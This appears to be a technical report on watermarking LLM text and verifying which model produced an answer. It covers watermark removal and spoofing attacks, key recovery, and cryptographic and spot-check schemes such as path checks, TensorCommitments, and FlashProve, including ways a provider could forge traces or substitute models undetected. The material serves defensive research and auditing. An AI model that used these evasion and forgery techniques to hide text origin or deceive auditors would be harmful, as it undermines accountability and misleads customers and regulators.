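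Rewriting designed to remove a watermark can evade detection much more effectively than a simple paraphrase. In one set of tests in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025), the detector caught only about 2% of the rewritten texts at a false positive rate of 1%, so it flagged them almost as rarely as unmarked texts. The method required no knowledge of how the watermark worked and no queries to the detector.

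Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) conclude that the law can't sensibly demand a watermark that survives everything. They propose certifying detectors before release, recalibrating them later and signing their reports.

Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. This is probably enough to identify text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, but it won't stop someone who wants to hide it and has another capable model to rewrite the text.

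### Forging the mark

A forger wants the detector to attribute his text to somebody else's model, for example to make a company look responsible for propaganda. *RLSpoofer* (2026) distinguishes three general methods.

**Small edits to marked text.** The forger changes a few words of a genuine answer, and the mark survives for the same reason it survives honest editing. With h = 1, inserting "not" into the 200-token example affects only the new token and the one after it, so z falls from 6.5 to 6.3 at worst, but the text may now mean the opposite. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which such edits turn praise into harsh criticism.

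**Feedback from the detector.** A forger who can query the detector freely can keep changing a text until it passes. Limiting access makes this harder. Anthropic currently offers detection only to approved organizations (such as regulators, researchers and news media) and some business customers. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that, with limited access, people who say the detector has wrongly flagged their writing can challenge the result only through the company that produced it.

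**Learned imitation.** The forger trains his own model on many marked answers. The model picks up their slight preferences for certain words in certain contexts, so its own texts carry the mark too. *DITTO* (2025) uses this effect for forgery and reports that the forger can make the false mark much stronger without a noticeable loss of quality. A positive result could therefore come from a model that the key's owner has never run, even if that model's developer only wanted cheap training data.

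For some schemes, a forger can even recover the key. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports using only a few samples to estimate the key of a scheme that leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The attack targeted a scheme other than SynthID-Text, but it shows that a watermark with no effect on quality is not necessarily hard to forge.

### Keys for deployments, users and runs

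A provider with several keys can tell which one marked a text. One key per product would identify the deployment, one per customer the user, and one per request the run. The provider wouldn't have to store every key, because it could derive each one by hashing a master key with the customer's or run's number.

Searching through many keys increases the risk of a false match. At a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, an unmarked text would match about 30 of a million keys. The threshold therefore has to be much higher, which requires longer texts. A score as high as the one in the worked example would be enough, since an unmarked text has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of scoring that high with any of a million keys. If the provider already suspects a particular run, it can test that run's key alone.

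The alternative is to hide a message in the text. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to carry 16, 32 or 64 bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 users or runs, and 32 bits can distinguish more than four billion. Detection worked best with about 100 tournament rounds rather than the usual 30.

Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about users, organizations or chats. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because text marked with a different key for each customer would look the same as text marked with one shared key. Only an audit of how the company manages its keys could show whether the claim is true.

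### The mark does not identify the model

A token's colour or tournament scores depend on the key and the tokens, not on the model's weights. A provider could therefore replace the advertised model with a quantized or much smaller one, keep the same sampler and key, and still produce text that passes the test. The test also doesn't check whether the computer did the model's arithmetic correctly. Unless someone has forged or imitated the mark, a detection shows that a sampler with the right key chose many of the words.

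Several models can also share a key, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) provides some evidence that Claude models do. The paper tests whether someone without the key can tell that a model's text is watermarked. Desyatirikov asked several Claude models to complete sentences with one of four fruits. Each sentence contained a 40-digit number, which had nine versions that differed only in the last digit. If a watermark hashes the preceding tokens, each version should shift the choice of fruit in its own direction, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

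In September, one fruit's average share varied by 57 percentage points across the nine numbers on Claude Fable 5.1, which carried the mark. On Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which did not yet carry it, the largest variation was 12 points. By November, Anthropic listed both as marked, and Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points. Its pattern had a correlation of 0.86 with Fable's. Two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had similar patterns.

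The simplest explanation is that these models share keys. If so, the mark can identify text as Claude's but not which Claude model wrote it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an unmarked open model varied by 59 points in the same test, and Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others. The change in Sonnet 5 is harder to dismiss, because the prompts were identical and the model refused none of them.

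Haiku 4.5 still had no clear pattern in November. Anthropic warns that it and five other older models may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes the temperature or the filters for unlikely tokens, but Desyatirikov used the default settings.

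## Committing to the whole computation and checking random parts

Unlike a text watermark, TOPLOC and DiFR can reveal a substituted model, but the verifier needs a GPU that can hold the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. The provider commits to all the activations of a run, and the verifier recomputes a few random ones.

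### How the path check works

After training, the model's developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the weights. Each check then takes four steps:

1. The provider runs the model, puts the activations into a second Merkle tree and sends its root along with the answer.
2. The verifier picks a random path through the network. It starts at a random output neuron (a neuron is a place in the network that holds one activation), moves to a random neuron that feeds into it, and continues until it reaches the input.
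3. The provider reveals the activations and weights that go into each neuron on the path, with the hashes that link them to the two roots.
4. The verifier checks the hashes and recomputes every neuron on the path.

For neuron j, the verifier checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the activations that feed into the neuron, the wᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

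The provider has to send the root before it learns the path. Otherwise it could compute that one path correctly and make up the rest.

### An honest run and a forged one

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with ReLU as φ:

h₁ = φ(2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = φ(−x₁ + x₂)

y = φ(h₁ + 3h₂)

For the input (1, 2), an honest provider gets h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 7. The verifier recomputes the output as 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 and then recomputes one of the hidden neurons. It gets 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 for h₁ or −1 + 2 = 1 for h₂, so the check passes whichever neuron it picks.

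Suppose the provider wants to claim an output of 10. If it changes only the output, the verifier's first calculation still gives 7, so the verifier catches the change. If the provider also changes h₂ to 2, the output passes, because 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. The verifier then moves to h₁ or h₂ with equal probability. At h₁ it finds no error, but at h₂ it calculates 1 instead of 2. The provider can move the error back towards the input but can't remove it, because the verifier knows the input.

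### Why isolated checks fail

A simpler test would recompute one neuron chosen at random from the whole network. In the example, this would detect the wrong h₂ one time in three, while checking a path detects it one time in two. If the provider changed only the output, the simpler test would still detect the change one time in three, while checking a path would detect it every time.

The difference is larger in deep networks. Anchuri and colleagues found that related models often compute nearly the same activations in their early layers, so a check there usually passes even if the provider ran the wrong model. Suppose a substitute model differs noticeably only in the last 2 of 32 equally large blocks of layers. A randomly picked neuron has a 1 in 16 chance of being in those blocks, but every path goes through them.

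### What a passed check guarantees

The formal guarantee covers a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to the activations which that model really produced. It rests on two conditions. The first is trace separation, which means that when two models give sufficiently different outputs, their execution traces also differ by at least a set amount, except with a small probability ε_sep. The other is that a random path exposes a difference of that size, except with a small probability ε_tst. The chance of missing the substitution is then at most

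ε_sep + ε_tst

If these rates were 1% and 5%, the check would miss at most 6% of such substitutions. Anchuri and colleagues explain how to measure both rates for a given pair of models but don't publish any measurements.

A passed check doesn't prove that every operation was correct, as a full cryptographic proof would. If one neuron in a layer of N is wrong, a single random path may have no more than a 1/N chance of finding it. A language model provider could run the right model and then raise the score of one token in the output layer. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path would have a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered score. The verifier could always start at the token the provider sent, but the provider could then lower the score of the token that should have won. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that protecting language models against arbitrary forgeries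 is an open problem.

The trace also ends at the scores, so it doesn't cover the sampler. As with TOPLOC, a cheaper model could therefore have written the text, and the verifier needs a seeded check such as Token-DiFR to rule that out.

### How far apart the models' traces are

Anchuri and colleagues tested trace separation on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, and on Llama-2-7B. For each neuron, they measured the difference between its true activation and the value it would compute given the other model's activations as input. They call this difference the separation value.

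| Models compared | Test data | Smallest separation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 for cats and dogs, and for dogs and squirrels | 3,522 dog photos, 50 paths each | 0.070 |
| Two ResNet-18s for cats and dogs, trained on different dog photos | 2,509 photos | 0.081 |
| Two ResNet-18s for different pairs of dog breeds | 26 photos, 250 paths each | 0.089 |
| Llama-2-7B with and without chat training | 25 texts | 0.013 |

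The Llama models' weights differ by only about 5%. Their average separation rises from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last, which fits the explanation of why isolated checks fail.

These results show that the traces differ, but they are weaker evidence that checking a path would expose the difference. A verifier can't calculate the separation because it doesn't know the true activations. In the small example, the true output is 7 and the forged hidden values lead to 10, so the separation at the output is 3. The output still passes the verifier's check because the provider committed to 10. If the provider submits the real trace of another model, inconsistencies are likely wherever the two models' weights differ, but the published figures don't measure them directly.

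The tests also leave out quantized copies. Anchuri and colleagues list quantization as future work, because an attacker might be able to hide changes in the rounding errors.

### How much rounding to tolerate

Rounding errors would make honest providers fail an exact comparison, so Anchuri and colleagues suggest accepting differences of up to 10⁻⁴. These errors are less of a problem here than in a full replay because every calculation starts from numbers the provider committed to, which keeps the errors from building up from layer to layer.

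The suggested tolerance looks comfortably wide enough for 32-bit arithmetic, since Cooper and colleagues found only small differences between GPUs, but too strict for 16-bit activations. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart in fp16 and 0.008 apart in bf16, so a single rounding step could make an honest provider fail. A tolerance wide enough for bf16 would be close to the smallest separation between the two Llama models. Anchuri and colleagues don't report how often honest runs on different hardware would fail.

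### Proofs in milliseconds

The protocol's main advantage is speed. Anchuri and colleagues compared it on Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, a system that proves every step cryptographically:

| | Path check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 megabytes | 0.18 megabytes |
| Time to verify | 12.4 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

Opening an entry of the Merkle tree takes another 0.007 milliseconds. The trace in this test has 192 tables, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. The provider hashes whole rows and saves time by committing only to the inputs of each matrix multiplication.

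One row from each table comes to 3.1 megabytes, which compression reduces to 1.6. The hashes add 0.1 megabytes, and including the weights roughly doubles the total. The real figure for a language model is probably higher, because attention layers combine information from all the earlier tokens, so checking one of their outputs takes more than one row.

The proofs also reveal actual weights and activations. This doesn't matter for an open model, but a company with a secret model would reveal a little more of it with every check. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the revealed numbers inside a cryptographic proof that covers only the path, which should still take much less computation than proving the entire run.

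### The forgeries that failed

Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways to forge a trace. The first was gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error. On Llama-2-7B, they used it to search for a false input that leads to the desired output. In about 3.5 million path evaluations, the average difference between the forged and true activations along a path never fell below 0.373. On a tiny network that classifies flowers, 78.6% of the forgeries came within 0.001 of the right values in the output layer, but none did so in all three layers.

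With inverse transforms, the attacker starts from the desired output and solves for the activations backwards, one layer at a time. Anchuri and colleagues tried this on the flower network. None of the 120 forgeries matched every layer to within 10⁻⁴, but about 12% did to within 0.01 and 73% to within 0.1, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance.

In logit swapping, the attacker swaps the scores of the most and least likely tokens, then adjusts activations near the start of the model to fit the new scores. This came much closer than gradient descent did on the same model, with a smallest difference of 0.031.

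These failures are little evidence of how a stronger attacker would do. The forged activations were far from the true ones, but a forger only needs numbers that are consistent with one another. In the logit-swapping attack, the altered activations pass through the genuine model, so the later layers are consistent with them even if they are far from the true values. The only inconsistency is where the attacker inserted the altered numbers. If he changed many numbers there, checking a random path would probably catch one. A better attack would search for a forgery that changes as few numbers as possible, and raising a single token's score requires no search.

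A method that Freivalds published in 1977 checks a whole layer's matrix multiplication at once. In the small example, the forged hidden layer is (4, 2). The verifier picks random multipliers, say 3 and 5, and computes 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. It then combines the two neurons' weights with the same multipliers, 3 × (2, 1) + 5 × (−1, 1) = (1, 8), and applies the result to the input, which gives 1 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 17. The mismatch exposes the forgery, whichever neuron is wrong. The correct layer, (4, 1), gives 17 both times.

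The verifier needs all of the layer's weights for this, and with real activations it also has to allow for rounding. *Seal, Then Sample* includes such checks only as separate diagnostics, which its software does not yet connect to the commitments.

### Repeating the check

A check that usually misses a forgery can still be useful if the verifier repeats it. Suppose 5% of paths expose a particular forgery. The chance that 60 independent paths all miss it is

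0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so 60 checks catch it about 95% of the time.

The verifier can check all 60 paths from a single answer, which requires about 200 megabytes of proofs, or one path from each of 60 answers. The second method needs less proof data per answer, but it tests the provider's general honesty and gives little evidence about any one answer. If the provider cheats on only a tenth of its answers, 60 of these checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance requires about 600 checks.

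The formula also assumes the checks are independent. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a similar protocol in which the provider commits to patterns that a separate network finds in the activations, and the verifier opens a few random token positions. The paper gives a correlation of 0.88 within a session, so four positions provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones.

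Checking more paths also raises the chance of a false alarm. A path through all 192 tables involves about 192 comparisons, so 60 paths involve about 11,500. If one in 10,000 honest comparisons failed, the chance of at least one failure would be 68%.

Penalties can make even a single check effective. If a provider saves one cent by cheating on an answer and the check has a 5% chance of detecting it, cheating loses money on average once the fine is above 19 cents. If the verifier checks only 1% of answers, the fine has to be about $20.

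These checks work only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the verifier will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, waits for the answers and the commitments, and only then reveals its identity and demands a proof. By then the provider has already committed to what it ran, so it can't switch to the right model.

The provider can't be allowed to pick the paths either, for example by deriving them from a hash of its own root, because it could keep making small changes to a forged trace until the resulting path missed the error. *VeriLLM* avoids this by generating the random choices only after all the machines have posted their commitments. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version that needs no live exchange to future work.

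### Two servers and a referee

A customer who pays two servers to run the same request gets a much stronger guarantee, as long as at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, a referee searches for the first activation on which they disagree. Canetti and colleagues developed this approach for general computing, and some blockchain networks use it to settle disputes.

In Anchuri and colleagues' version, each server lists the activations in the order the model computes them, adds to each a hash of all the activations before it, and commits to the whole list. The referee then compares the servers' middle entries. If these match, everything before them matches too, because each entry includes a hash of the earlier activations, so the servers first disagree somewhere in the second half. Otherwise, they first disagree at the middle entry or earlier. Each round halves the part left to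 search, so a trace of 50 million activations, about the size of the one in the Llama test, takes 26 rounds.

In the small example, the honest server lists 1, 2, 4, 1, 7 and the forger lists 1, 2, 4, 2, 10. The middle entries match, so the referee looks further along and finds the first disagreement at h₂. The servers agree on the inputs to h₂, so the referee needs to recompute only that neuron. It gets 1 and accepts the honest server's answer. This method works even if the forger changed only one activation among millions.

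The drawbacks are that the customer pays for two runs and that the servers could collude. Rounding is also a bigger problem than in the path check. Two honest servers with different GPUs will get different results almost immediately, so the search will end at a harmless rounding difference instead of a real error.

*Verde* (2025) solves this by fixing the order of the additions, so that honest servers get identical bits on different hardware. *TAO* (2025) accepts the differences and changes the search. One party divides the computation into slices, and the other reruns each slice and compares the results. It checks the whole range of differences, from the smallest to the largest, against limits measured beforehand for each type of operation. The search continues in a slice that exceeds its limits.

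### TensorCommitments: polynomials instead of hashes

TensorCommitments, which Baser and colleagues published in February 2026 and later revised, also has the provider commit first and answer random questions afterwards. The provider commits to the activations that leave each block of the model. It arranges them on a multidimensional grid and fits a polynomial through them, much as TOPLOC does with its 128 activations. It then evaluates the polynomial, in scrambled form, at a point that nobody knows, which gives a 48-byte commitment. Two different polynomials almost never have the same value at a randomly chosen point, so the provider can't change the activations later. A tree combines these commitments into a single 48-byte root.

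Someone has to create the secret point, publish scrambled values derived from it and then destroy it. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Merkle trees need no such setup, and they don't rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

After receiving the root, the verifier chooses some blocks and some activations within them. The provider reveals each chosen activation and the numbers the model used to compute it. The verifier checks these against the commitments, then recomputes each activation with its own copy of the weights and accepts small differences from the revealed value.

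| | Path check | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Model and length of text | Llama-2-7B, 64 tokens | Llama-2-13B, 512 tokens |
| Provider's main extra work | 5.8 milliseconds | 98.6 milliseconds |
| Verifier's work | 12.4 milliseconds | 12.2 milliseconds |
| Data sent for the check | About 3.4 megabytes | 880 bytes, plus the inputs for the recomputed activations |
| What the verifier has to store | The root of the weights | The weights |

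The provider's extra work adds 0.97% to a run of about 10 seconds. Neither verifier needs a GPU, but storing the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 26 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

Baser and colleagues also report that verification is over 1,400 times faster than with a Merkle tree. They compared the two using trees with 64 branches at every node, which puts the Merkle tree at a disadvantage because each proof must include 63 other hashes per level. A Merkle tree that joins hashes in pairs needs only 24 hashes per proof for the same 16.8 million entries, so the practical advantage is probably much smaller.

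On Llama-2-13B, TensorCommitments detected attacks with an accuracy of 96%, compared with about 83% for TOPLOC. The accuracy was between 95 and 96% on three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Baser and colleagues also simulated three ways in which a provider might cut costs:

| Change to the model | TensorCommitments | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing weights with a cheaper approximation | 92% | 73% |
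| Skipping layers | 99% | 97% |
| Computing in 4 bits instead of 16 | 90% | 62% |

The largest improvement is on 4-bit computation. But the figures don't show how often honest runs failed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from a stricter threshold.

The verifier can't check every block, so it prefers those where changes are most likely to affect the output, judging by patterns in their weights. A provider that knows this rule can make its changes elsewhere. When the verifier always followed the rule, all such changes went undetected, although only 4% of them altered the output. When it chose blocks at random, only 20% of the attacks went undetected, but more than half of these altered the output. Baser and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the two methods, so that every block has some chance of being checked.

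If the verifier selects an altered block with probability p, checks k of its activations, and a share ρ of them are wrong by more than the tolerance, the chance of catching the provider is at least

p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

With p = 50%, k = 20 and ρ = 10%, the chance of detection is 44%. If only one activation in 4,096 is wrong, the chance falls to 0.24%, so a provider that can confine its changes to a few activations will usually escape this check too.

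## Cryptographic proofs tied to committed weights: FlashProve

Unlike random spot checks, a full cryptographic proof covers every operation in the run, so a single wrong activation makes it fail. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, can produce them for a model with 400 billion parameters. The customer checks them without a GPU and without seeing the weights.

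Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs tied to committed weights as a defence against secretly substituted models and attackers who tamper with the tokens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the company calls the project "intermediate progress".

### From the weights to a checked answer

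FlashProve works in four stages:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, once per model.
2. The model answers the customer's request, and the provider keeps a record of the input and output.
3. Separate hardware repeats the computation from the record and builds a proof that the committed weights lead to this output.
4. The customer's software takes the commitment, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

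The customer doesn't have to wait for the proof. As 孙 (2026) notes in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, this means that a customer may act on a tampered answer before the check fails, and that nobody can take back information that has already leaked.

The proof is a zkSNARK. SNARK stands for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". According to Lean's *ArkLib*, such a proof is typically far smaller than the computation, and checking it takes much less computation than repeating the work. "Non-interactive" means the prover sends one message and answers no questions. "Of knowledge" means the prover must hold the secret data, in this case weights that match the commitment. The letters "zk", for zero-knowledge, mean the proof reveals nothing else about that data. FlashProve hides the weights, the activations and the choice of sub-networks, but not the model's architecture.

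### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of a language model's work consists of sums of products. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without computing it. Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and receives the activations 1, 3, 2 and 4. The provider claims that

1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 29

Number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits x and y. Two formulas then produce the lists:

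w(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

a(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y

At position 10, for example, w is 3 and a is 2. The formulas also have values where the lists have no entries, such as at x = 5, and the protocol makes use of them:

1. The provider adds up the products w · a for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, p(x) = 7 + 11x + 4x². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 7 + 22 = 29.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes p(5) = 162.
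3. The provider sends the product at x = 5 as a formula in y, q(y) = 66 + 28y + 2y². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 66 + 96 = 162.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and computes q(3) = 168. It compares this with w(5, 3) · a(5, 3) = 14 × 12 = 168.

The verifier needs only one number that depends on the weights, 14, and one that depends on the activations, 12. The commitments prevent the provider from making these up.

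Now suppose the provider claims a sum of 30. It could send 7 + 12x + 4x², which passes the check in step 1. But at x = 5 this formula gives 167, while the true products add up to 162. The provider then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last comparison exposes it unless a false formula and the true one agree at a randomly picked value. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two values at most. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve calculates modulo a 64-bit prime, so there are at least 18 quintillion values to pick from.

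A sumcheck takes two rounds for a sum of four products and only 20 for a sum of a million. According to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, one proof contains about 2,000 sumchecks. For steps that are not sums of products, such as rounding, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

### What the hash function does

An ordinary Merkle tree over the weight file would not be enough for this protocol. The verifier needs values such as w(5, 3), which aren't in the file, and opening a few random weights would probably miss a single altered one.

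FlashProve therefore stretches the weights with a Reed–Solomon code before hashing them. The code fits a polynomial through the weights, much as TOPLOC does with activations, and records its value at many extra points. The two weights 3 and 5, for example, could become

3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17

If the second weight is 6 instead, the list becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, and seven of the eight entries change. The provider hashes the stretched list into a Merkle tree with BLAKE2b. A verifier who opens a few random entries will almost certainly notice if the provider used other weights.

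The hash function also replaces the verifier's random picks. After each message, the provider hashes everything so far and uses the result as the next pick. If the provider changes a formula to suit the pick, the pick changes too. A cheating provider could still keep trying new formulas until a pick suited one of them. This same weakness is why the provider can't choose its own paths in Anchuri and colleagues' spot checks. But FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, so cheating this way would take around 2¹²⁸ tries.

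In the toy example, the verifier learns that w(5, 3) is 14, and four such values would reveal all four weights. FlashProve masks these values with random numbers to keep the weights secret, but each batch of proofs opens more of the stretched list, and the masking can protect only a limited amount of it. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches per commitment. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to commit again after about 16.5 million requests.

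The design uses no elliptic curves. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Anthropic therefore expects it to withstand quantum computers.

### One token or the whole reply

In the main test, every request filled a window of 1,024 tokens, and each proof showed only that the next token was the committed model's top choice. This is much less than Constantin's claim that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

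An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. It did not measurably change the proving time, presumably because the proof must cover the model's computation on all the tokens either way. But Solberg points out that this setting applies a looser rule than requiring each token to be the one with the highest score.

The looser rule is necessary because FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses only integers. A proof needs one exact right answer for every operation, which floating-point arithmetic doesn't provide. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer version's top token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest provider that serves the 16-bit model would therefore fail roughly one in 11 to 15 single-token proofs. If every token of a 100-token reply had to match, and mismatches were independent, even the lower rate would let only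 about one honest reply in 1,000 pass. (A model's own replies are more predictable than Wikipedia, so the real figure is probably better.)

A provider can avoid this problem by serving customers the integer version. Otherwise it must rely on the looser rule, which may also accept text from a similar but cheaper model. The provider would then run the committed model only to build the proofs, as in the forgery that TOPLOC can't detect.

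Three other restrictions matter in practice:

- FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so it can't show that the provider drew the tokens fairly.
- It doesn't check where the reply ends. If a provider cuts an answer short, the proof is valid for the shorter answer.
- The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. A chatbot's standing instructions can be longer than that.

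### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta, using one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives most of these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per commitment |
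| Commitment that each customer downloads | 6.5 megabytes |
| Proving speed in batches of 24 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for one 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to verify a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times as much |

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the window, including the prompt. The main test checked only one output token per request. A batch of 24 requests took about 223 seconds, which averages to one checked output token every 9.3 seconds. The setting that checks whole replies reached 39.1 reply tokens per second.

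Batching helps because the requests share the work of opening the commitment. A request on its own took 58 seconds. Razzaq reports that batches of 64 were slightly faster than batches of 24 but unreliable on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Maverick's structure helps even more, because only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters take part in computing each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer uses one of 128 sub-networks for each token, plus one that is always active. FlashProve proves that the active sub-networks were computed correctly and that each token went to the right one of the 128. The weights take up 232 gigabytes, so the prover keeps them in main memory and moves them to the GPU a section at a time.

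VerInf, the only earlier system to prove the same model, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check. 杨 credits FlashProve with a 5,500-fold speed-up, which is about the ratio of 14.3 hours to FlashProve's 9.3 seconds. But VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, while FlashProve ran on a data-centre GPU and spread its computation over 24 requests. The comparison shows real progress, though much of the speed-up comes from the hardware and batching.

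### The baseline for the overhead

Constantin says the overhead of 70 to 95 times is relative to running the model normally. 孙 and *FlashProve-Next* both specify that the baseline is prefill, the stage in which a server reads the prompt in one parallel pass. Anthropic measured this with vLLM on eight H100s. The prover needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM for the same batch of requests, and about 94 times as much as vLLM at vLLM's highest tested load.

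Generating a reply takes longer than reading a prompt of the same length, so FlashProve's overhead looks higher against the chosen baseline than it would against a complete request. The whole-reply test suggests that each 1,024-token window contains about 360 reply tokens on average. If each reply token takes three to five times as long to generate as to read, which is the range Karvonen and colleagues give for replay, the overhead for the complete request is about 30 to 55 times.

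Other differences work in the opposite direction. GPU time excludes the prover's 24 CPU cores and roughly 290 gigabytes of main memory. The two programs also ran different versions of the model: vLLM used 8-bit floating-point numbers, while FlashProve converted a 4-bit release into integers. Nobody has published a comparison that uses the same version both to generate complete replies and to prove them, which a provider would need to set a price.

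### Proving one request in a hundred

Few providers would pay this much for every answer, but they could prove a random sample. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, each the size of those in the test, and proves 1% of them:

10,000 proofs × 9.3 seconds ≈ 26 GPU-hours

That is slightly more than one H100 can do in a day, and it costs about $78 at a rental price of $3 an hour. By Anthropic's measurements, prefill for all million requests takes about 36 GPU-hours, so proving the sample adds 72%, or up to 94% on the less favourable comparison. By the estimate above, it adds 30 to 55% to the GPU time for complete requests. Proving one request in 1,000 would take a tenth as much GPU time.

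If every proof strictly checked the whole answer, a provider that sent 300 answers from the wrong model would have a 95% chance of being asked to prove at least one of them.

Single-token proofs are much weaker because a cheaper model often picks the same token. If it does so 80% of the time, each dishonest answer has only a 0.2% chance of exposure, and it takes about 1,500 dishonest answers for the chance of catching at least one to reach 95%. Spot checks require the auditor to draw the sample after the answers have gone out, which is possible here because FlashProve builds its proofs afterwards.

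### What the Lean proofs establish

An error in a proof system can let a dishonest provider prove a false claim, and few people can read the code well enough to find such an error. For this reason, and because Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, the team stated the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Lean files make up 95.2% of the published repository, or almost 400 megabytes, according to 杨.

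The Lean proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it is proven to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and has no such guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out a forged proof that only the C++ version would accept. A cautious customer could run the Lean verifier on the answers that matter most.

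Pogorelec reports a more basic gap. The system exists as a paper, as a protocol in Lean and as running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match. Suppose the Lean definition of a valid answer left out the requirement that the input is the customer's own prompt. The computer would still confirm the theorem, but the theorem would not protect the customer. Only a person who reads the definitions can notice this, and the repository includes a visual tool to help. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, in *VEIL*, give the same warning about a related proof system that AI largely formalized. (Dalal also worked on FlashProve.)

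Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in it could leak the provider's weights by leaving some of the numbers unmasked. The customer is safe from such a bug because it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

### Earlier proofs and cheaper alternatives

zkLLM set the standard in 2024 by proving runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Its proofs are much smaller than FlashProve's, but they rely on elliptic curves. Later papers often cite it for the cost of the whole field. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, from February 2026, gives the slowdown of zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times. FlashProve's results have overtaken that figure.

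Solberg's Sable, by contrast, proves a complete reply, including the random sampling and the point where the reply stops, but it doesn't hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Covers sampling | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
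| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes | 111 to 500 megabytes |
| Time to verify on one CPU core | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run as its own integer engine takes to compute it, which is yet another baseline for overhead. Its exact arithmetic also changes some of the model's outputs. On Wikipedia text, the integer version of one model chose the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the integer versions stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Token mismatches therefore seem to do little harm to the answers, even though they would make an exact proof fail.

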